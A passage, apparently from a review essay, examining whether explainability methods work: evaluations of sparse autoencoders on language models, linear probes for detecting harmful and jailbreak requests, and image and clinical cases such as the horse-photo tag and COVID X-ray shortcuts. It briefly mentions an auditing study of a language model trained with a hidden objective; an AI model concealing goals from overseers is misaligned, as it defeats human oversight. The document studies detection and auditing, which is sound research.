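W, b, c and the directions d_j are learned. In our example, a good encoder would take the dot product of (2, 0) with each of the three directions, which gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and the decoder multiplies the debt direction by 2 to get (2, 0) back.

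Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active. Without it, latents of 2, 0 and 0 would have the same loss as latents of 3, 1 and 1, because both reconstruct (2, 0). The penalty adds 2λ to the loss for the first set and 5λ for the second. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

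An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728 latents, far too many for people to label, so researchers use another language model to label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a latent and asked it to describe briefly what they had in common. A separate GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess whether each of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so random guesses would be right 50 per cent of the time. The share of correct guesses is the latent's *auto-interpretability score*.

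A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not that the language model uses the concept or even learned it in training.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the 2018 randomisation tests of saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score each latent, they gave a language model a description of the latent and a text with some words highlighted, and had it judge whether the highlighted words were the ones that activated the latent.

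In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every occurrence of every word. The scores fell to about chance, so the measure can detect when there is nothing to find.

A random network differs from this control because it still treats the same word the same way each time. If its input is a sparse mixture x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list z. A real network does more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it.

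Many of the latents from the random models only detected a word. One latent in an untrained model responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches and about Asics shoes. Another, in a randomised model, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is easy to predict when such a latent will be active, but its activity doesn't depend on what the word means.

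Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent and found that the trained and random models differed. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, the range did not grow with depth, and latents with a wider range tended to have worse descriptions.

This result is less damaging than the one for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed, because the autoencoders did find different things in trained and random models, although the scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from a trained model, but their result means that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned.

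### Measures that can tell the difference

Other measures separate trained from random models more clearly. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a layer of Pythia-1B before and after the model's own training, and compared them on several tests.

One was *sparse probing*, which finds the single latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Another tested whether an autoencoder could help remove a bias. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to use gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most closely related to gender to zero and tested the classifier on a balanced group. If the autoencoder had separated gender from profession, the classifier should have become more accurate.

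The autoencoders for the trained model did much better on both tests. Their reconstructed activations also preserved the model's predictions better, though their auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher.

Some of this advantage comes from the language model. Even without an autoencoder, a classifier that used all the activations was right 94 per cent of the time with the trained model and 84 per cent with the random one. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed their tests to compare autoencoders for the same model. The random model scored higher on one test, which measures whether removing the latents for one category leaves other categories unaffected. They think this higher score is misleading, because the random model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with.

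So autoencoders can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but other measures show this better than the most widely used scores, those for reconstruction and auto-interpretability.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four leading autoencoder designs on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

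They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of at least one latent. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same.

| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
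|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic setting, where features are rare, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, which on its own could give the impression that they had learned much the same thing. In the simpler setting, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, even though its explained variance was about 0.67.

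The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so the 7 to 9 per cent is not quite as bad as it sounds. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for roughly 55 per cent of all occasions when a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent, TopK's share, account for almost 99 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore be a decent guide to what a model usually represents and still miss nearly all the rare concepts, which would be a serious weakness for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

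It is uncertain how far these results apply to real models. Heap and colleagues ran a similar simulation with only twice as many features as dimensions, and their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly at the right sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions because practical autoencoders have similarly large numbers of latents. But researchers choose the number of latents, and the true ratio of features to dimensions in a language model is unknown.

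The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. In an additional test with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the other designs did much worse.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on activations from real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

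- a *frozen decoder*, in which the latents' directions stay random and only the rest of the autoencoder learns
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, in which each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point
- a *frozen encoder*, in which random weights largely determine which texts activate each latent.

In the paper's summary, the restricted versions score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model without disturbing others. For example, researchers might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

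These pairs make the restricted versions look better than any single one of them was. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Here are the results for the BatchTopK design on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
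| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get no credit for the first and nearly full credit for the second, so it would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly higher. One restricted autoencoder for another model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.485 on editing even though its explained variance was 0 and its probing was no better than guessing.

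The soft-frozen decoder matched full training on editing, but it is also the least random of the three. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the rule allows the latent to move to 0.8r + 0.6u. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given concept, so each latent could reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing straight at a given concept, but pointing partly towards it may be enough to edit a fact.

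A stricter version of the rule, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, helps to answer this objection because it limits a latent's similarity to a chosen concept to about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68, still close to the 0.72 for full training.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that random directions do well at probing because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with any given concept. Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.65 on the same layer without any autoencoder, by picking out single activations. If the two set-ups are comparable, the difference between using no autoencoder and using a fully trained one is only about 0.07.

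Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained BatchTopK scored 0.81 on probing, compared with 0.76 for the best restricted version.

The random baselines therefore don't quite match the trained autoencoders in some of these results. But if an autoencoder with random directions can score 0.69 on probing, a trained one's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

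### Comparisons with simpler tools

Even an autoencoder that misses most of the true features could be useful if it did some job better than existing tools. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post comparing autoencoders with *linear probes* for detecting harmful user requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, in this case harmful and harmless requests.

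They trained both kinds of detector on requests that included several jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They tested the detectors on different collections of requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder detector to do better on these, because a detector based on a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns from the training examples.

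The opposite happened. The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar requests. Detectors based on a single latent did worse. Those based on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but did less well on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat conversations improved the autoencoders but didn't close the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information, since a probe that used their reconstructions instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests.

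Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the post's discussion that this was not a good test of autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke a model's activations down perfectly might not produce detectors that work better on new data. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they were now more confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won. But one of them replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because it suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

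A broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. Detectors based on autoencoders sometimes beat simpler ones on individual datasets, so the researchers tested whether adding autoencoders to the simpler methods helped. These combinations did not consistently beat combinations of simpler methods alone. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they had worked hard to find a strong alternative.

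Researchers have also used autoencoders to *steer* models, for example by adding a latent's direction to the activations so that the model writes more about a concept. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods and found that even simple ones outperformed autoencoders.

This result may have been too pessimistic. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that, on the same benchmark, autoencoders can come close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. They used a supervised procedure to choose and label the latents. Their result suggests that the autoencoders contained useful directions that the usual labelling had missed. But supervision also removes part of the appeal of autoencoders, which is that they can find concepts nobody specified in advance.

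### Looking for the unexpected

A linear probe can detect only what someone has thought to label, so defenders of autoencoders say the main value of autoencoders is discovery. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found an example in their own data. When they looked for latents that separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the best was a latent for question marks. They realised that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could do well by relying on question marks instead of harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before making the comparison.

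This also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. The main result therefore understates what the autoencoder contributed. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

But other tools might have revealed it. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to find misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but got similar results with simple methods, such as reading the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

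Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, is another case often mentioned in favour of sparse autoencoders. Marks, who worked on it, lists it among the tasks for which autoencoder-based techniques at first seemed the best available. Searching the training data by meaning then turned out to be a good alternative. He concluded that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had realised.

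That alternative is available only to people who have the training data. An outside auditor might have a model's activations but not its training data, and could still find an autoencoder useful. The success of the search therefore weakens the game as evidence that autoencoders are necessary, but it doesn't show that they didn't help.

Marks sees more promise in using sparse autoencoders to remove a known bias when nobody has data that isolates it. With the classifier of professors and nurses, for example, someone could inspect the latents it uses and switch off those related to gender. Here too, a simple method, deleting gendered words from the text, later turned out to work well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the approach would succeed on harder problems, where no list of words would be enough, but he still thinks the argument for it is sound.

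He also accepts a modest description of the method as "a tool that does fancy clustering" and loosely connects the clusters to what happens inside the model. Such a tool can suggest what to investigate next, but it cannot list all of a model's concepts, which he thinks many people had hoped it would do.

### Did the label protect the method?

Sparse autoencoders do not fit well with the claim that the language of explainability shields weak methods from criticism, because some of the harshest results came from people who had helped develop them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on the JumpReLU design and on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. Both also co-wrote the DeepMind post and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. This overlap makes the two negative results less independent, but it also makes bias against the method an unlikely explanation for them. Kantamneni's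 group wrote in its post, "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

In the March 2025 post, DeepMind's team said it was giving fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, citing its own results, those of other groups and the shortage of convincing successes. It said it was not giving up on autoencoders and expected them to remain useful in some situations, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour.

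These doubts count against the strong form of the credit reading, in which calling a method interpretable stops anyone from checking it. Heap and colleagues note that researchers had tried a randomised control as early as 2023, in a paper by Bricken and colleagues that helped to popularise sparse autoencoders. The paper compared trained and random single-layer models, and the auto-interpretability scores distinguished the two.

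A weaker form of the criticism still holds. That early success did not carry over to larger models, and researchers had trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 before Heap and colleagues showed how little one could conclude from the scores. Smith and colleagues themselves think the field had invested somewhat too much in the method. Readable descriptions and high scores probably encouraged this, although the hope of one day understanding a model completely would have drawn researchers to it anyway.

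Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the difference on each measure. Each of their training runs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so computing time would rarely be a good reason to skip the check.

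## Explanation methods that found real faults

DeepMind's team found a flaw in its data through a latent for question marks. Researchers have also used heatmaps and readable models to find serious faults, and in the best cases they confirmed the fault by other means. These cases are the strongest evidence against the sweeping claim that explanation methods don't work.

### The tag on the horse photographs

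*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that recognise objects in photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of numbers. Both were very accurate on test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs.

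The researchers made heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the program's score for a label, f(x), and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs at each step. The pixels' scores R_p therefore add up to the original score:

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

The neural network's heatmap of a horse photograph highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of horse photographs. Accuracy on the test images could not reveal the problem, because they came from the same collection and had the same tags.

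To check this, the researchers altered the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Someone who distrusts heatmaps can accept this result, because it depends only on the classifier's outputs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that such findings can help people improve a model or dataset, but they present only a diagnosis, not a repaired classifier.

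They also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the better program. Inspecting heatmaps by hand is slow, so they wrote software called SpRAy that groups similar ones. With it, they found that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, the strips added at the edges to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. A manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 categories had missed this fault.

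### COVID-19 models and the marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), three of its researchers suspected the networks were relying on a shortcut, because there was so little training data for the new disease. They published their investigation as a preprint, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), and in a journal the following year. The figures below come from the preprint.

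They trained networks the same way the earlier groups had. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, would predict the label perfectly. For comparison, they built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences.

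DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen positive X-ray higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, websites and an American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in one Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

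The first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second about 60 per cent. Simpler models did no better. Performance still dropped when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

They then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares each image with many reference images instead of one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

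To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent (converted from the odds they report). The network still classified the positive X-ray as positive, but the odds fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's score more than swapping the letters did, and that none lowered the positive X-ray's score more.

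They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. This raised the score far more than most random patches did, but the estimated probability stayed below 1 per cent. The letters and the shoulders therefore both influenced the score, but their practical importance differed greatly in these examples, and the heatmaps alone would not have revealed that difference.

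Heatmaps were only partly responsible for this discovery. The researchers had suspected a shortcut from the start, and the drop in accuracy at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues, who want hospitals to validate models instead of asking for explanations, could fairly say that validation caught the fault. The heatmaps helped identify its cause, which someone would need to know to fix the data.

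Heatmaps may still reveal a shortcut that external tests miss because both datasets contain it. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning in their two datasets, so even the AUC of 0.76 may overstate how well the network recognises the disease.

The practical consequences are hard to trace. The researchers recommended collecting X-rays that match the patients a system will serve and training networks to predict more clinically relevant labels, such as how severe the signs of disease are, but they did not present a corrected network. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". It also reports that several hospitals had deployed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for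 patients or only for research.

### A readable model that lowered the risk for asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned readable rules, and these revealed a fault. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

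This was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that sent such patients home because of the rule would have put them in great danger.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its readable models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. The team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. It knew ways to correct them for asthma, but could not tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned. It chose logistic regression because anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

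Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients. They used a more flexible kind of interpretable model, in which

g(predicted risk) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features, and g converts the risk to a scale on which the effects can be added. The model consists only of these curves, so a doctor can look at all 56. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

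The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert could repair the model by setting this curve to zero or redrawing it. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted further investigation before anyone changed those curves. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the rules from the 1990s had not revealed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. This supports the earlier team's worry about what else the neural networks might have learned.

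The model uses the asthma curve to calculate the risk, so nobody needed to test whether the curve was faithful. The reason for the pattern did need outside confirmation, because no measure of the model's accuracy could have supplied it. Caruana and colleagues give the role of intensive care as a known fact about how hospitals treated these patients.

A test at a second hospital would not have helped either if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether a patient needs that care has to know who would die without it.

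The asthma case is probably the best argument for being able to read a model, but it isn't evidence for heatmaps or SHAP, because the model was interpretable and the explanation was not post hoc. The researchers only inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The case therefore counts against the view that explainability is worthless in general, but critics who object only to post hoc explanations could cite it in support.

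Such a model may also be harder to repair than it seems. The data included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often occur with asthma, so their curves could still reflect some of the benefit of intensive care after an expert had corrected the asthma curve.

### Planting faults to see who finds them

To learn how often explanations miss a fault, researchers have to create faults themselves and check whether the explanations reveal them, because successful cases do not include the misses.

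Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested explanation methods on four kinds of fault. In the first, they placed every bird in their training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network told sky from bamboo in 97 per cent of pictures without animals, so it had learned to use the background. The heatmaps they tested put weight on the background.

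The other faults were harder to see:

- *Wrong labels.* The researchers gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label. A heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like one from a network trained with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 on the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical.
- *Lost weights.* They replaced some of a network's weights with random numbers, as a programming error might. As in the randomisation test from 2018, Guided Backpropagation barely responded. The same was true of several related methods.
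- *Unfamiliar images.* They gave networks pictures of a kind they had not been trained on. Some heatmaps looked similar to those from a suitable network, although the ranking of the pixels was quite different.

Some versions of LRP, the technique behind the horse discovery, were among the methods whose heatmaps barely changed when a model lost its learned weights. The conclusion about the horse classifier still holds because it depends on the altered photographs. A heatmap method with a known weakness can still suggest something worth checking.

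Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs that recognise animals. The participants saw pictures of dogs, a program's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the program for sale.

For a sound program, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3, depending on the heatmap. For the one that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the program anyway. Participants rejected programs with the other faults more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The researchers point out that people can easily judge whether a dog's breed is named correctly, and might rely more on heatmaps for an unfamiliar task.

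### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the background experiment knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis on knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

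The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and used a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut linked to one category. To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other categories. They called the network faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the linked category, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched with each of the three shortcuts.

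They then compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the range of similarity across four heatmap methods:

| Images | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The first column shows that the heatmaps often marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. For gradient maps of dog photographs, the sound network's score (0.76) was even higher than the faulty one's (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blurred-background problem, even to someone who was looking for it.

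The researchers also considered an engineer who has only images without the shortcut. They compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert her to the fault. This is the least convincing part of their analysis, because when the shortcut was a tag, three of the four methods produced different maps for the two kinds of network, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer would normally have no sound network for comparison, and two sound networks trained separately can also produce different maps.

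For a more direct test, they recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. Participants rated programs for recognising dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. One group saw only the predictions and another also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, affects the output. The last group saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The median ratings were:

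| Shown with the predictions | Not told, sound program | Not told, faulty program | Told, sound program | Told, faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know about the shortcut, because no group of these people clearly rejected the faulty program. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected it.

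This verdict seems slightly too harsh. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty program a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated them equally. A tester who rates a faulty program 3 has not stopped its sale, but might investigate further. The result also counts against the credit reading, because no explanation made the faulty program more attractive. Jabbour's experiment with clinicians and biased models gave no sign of such an effect either.

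*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some of them may be effective. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that usefulness for debugging is hard to measure and that results from current tests may not carry over to real situations. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a similar exercise, but it used a hidden objective in a language model instead of a planted shortcut.

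The experiments are consistent with the horse discovery, even though nobody had suspected that shortcut either. Some of the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined had the tag. If a fifth of them had it, the chance that 20 randomly chosen photographs would all lack it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If only one in a hundred had it, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Someone who looks at a few heatmaps will therefore probably come across a common shortcut but miss a rare one. Sorting thousands of heatmaps by computer helps find rare shortcuts, but a person still has to recognise that a group of maps is suspicious.

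### Successes get published

The published cases probably make explanation methods look better at finding faults than they are, because a team that discovers its horse classifier relies on a tag has an interesting paper, while a team that sees nothing unusual in its heatmaps has much less to report. The second team also may not know whether its model is sound or the heatmaps missed a fault.

Suppose 100 teams use heatmaps to inspect their models, 30 of the models rely on a shortcut, and the heatmaps help ten of those 30 teams find it. If only those ten teams publish, readers see ten successes and no failures, even though the heatmaps missed two thirds of the faults. Readers also would not hear about any teams that wasted weeks on false alarms.

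The individual cases remain valid despite this bias. The model classified the tagged Ferrari as a "horse" regardless of how many other searches failed, and one such result disproves the claim that explanation methods never find faults. But we cannot estimate how often they do from a collection of successes. The planted-fault experiments are more informative about that rate, although they cover only a few kinds of fault in image networks.

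We may also hear more about the faults that heatmaps show clearly. A tag or a letter occupies a particular place in an image, so a heatmap can highlight it and a reader can understand the problem at once. Other shortcuts, such as image sharpness, affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for these that used networks trained to test for one kind of shortcut each, rather than explanations. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut.

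They found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for. But a heatmap might well have missed these, because a difference in sharpness affects the whole X-ray and leaves no particular spot to highlight.

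## What separates a debugging tool from an explanation that can justify a decision

After heatmaps highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues altered the photographs to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. DeGrave and colleagues did a similar test by swapping the letters on two X-rays. These are *debugging uses*, in which researchers use the explanation to find a possible problem and a separate test to confirm it or rule it out.

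In a *justifying use*, the explanation is itself the evidence. If Maria's bank tells her it refused the loan because of her debts, it expects her to accept the decision for that reason, and she cannot rerun the model to check.

A radiologist can use the same heatmap as a lead or as a justification. She uses it as a lead when a bright patch prompts her to check the X-ray again and she finds a nodule she had missed. If she instead accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia because the patch lies over a lung, she is using the heatmap as a justification.

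### Fifty leads or 10,000 reasons

Suppose an explanation tool is right 20 per cent of the time. Developers at Maria's bank use it to look for faults in the loan model and get 50 leads, each of which takes half an hour to check. After 25 hours they have discarded 40 false leads and found 10 real faults. Most banks would consider two and a half hours per fault a good use of time.

If the bank used the same tool to give reasons to 10,000 refused applicants, it would misinform 8,000 of them, and they would have no practical way of finding out. Even if the tool were right 90 per cent of the time, the bank would misinform 1,000 people.

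The debugging use looks good here only because the checks are quick. If each check required retraining a model for a week, the 50 leads would take almost a year. The tool also has to find faults more often than random selection would. If developers could pick leads at random and find a fault one time in five, the tool has contributed nothing.

We also can't tell from the ten faults how many others the tool missed. A developer who sees nothing suspicious in the explanations and concludes that the model is sound is now using them to justify the model, because no further test supports that conclusion.

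### Who uses explanations in companies

Companies seem to use explanations mainly for debugging. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with more than thirty people from twenty organisations. Some were data scientists who hoped to use explanations, and others described how their organisations already did. The most common users were machine-learning engineers and research scientists, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Organisations mostly kept the explanations in-house rather than showing them to the people affected by the model.

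Similarly, only three of the 34 respondents in the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal. If this is typical, a wrong explanation usually wastes some of an engineer's time rather than misleading an applicant. However, both samples are small, and the interviews are several years old.

Data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools, according to work by Kaur and colleagues cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems. An engineer who releases a model because some SHAP scores look sensible has used those scores to justify it, even if the company calls this debugging. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations had not clearly defined what they wanted explanations for, which makes it easier to mistake justification for debugging.

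### Explanation methods as diagnostics

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) propose that researchers treat explanation methods as diagnostics, each of which answers a narrow question about a model. They compare these methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's overall health. They would call existing methods only potential diagnostics until someone has tested them rigorously on a specific problem.

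In the main example, a data scientist worries that her network recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. She and a researcher first narrow the task from "debug the model" to checking whether the network uses one object to detect another that usually appears with it. They leave aside the opposite case, in which the network relies on an object that rarely appears with a racket, because it is harder to test.

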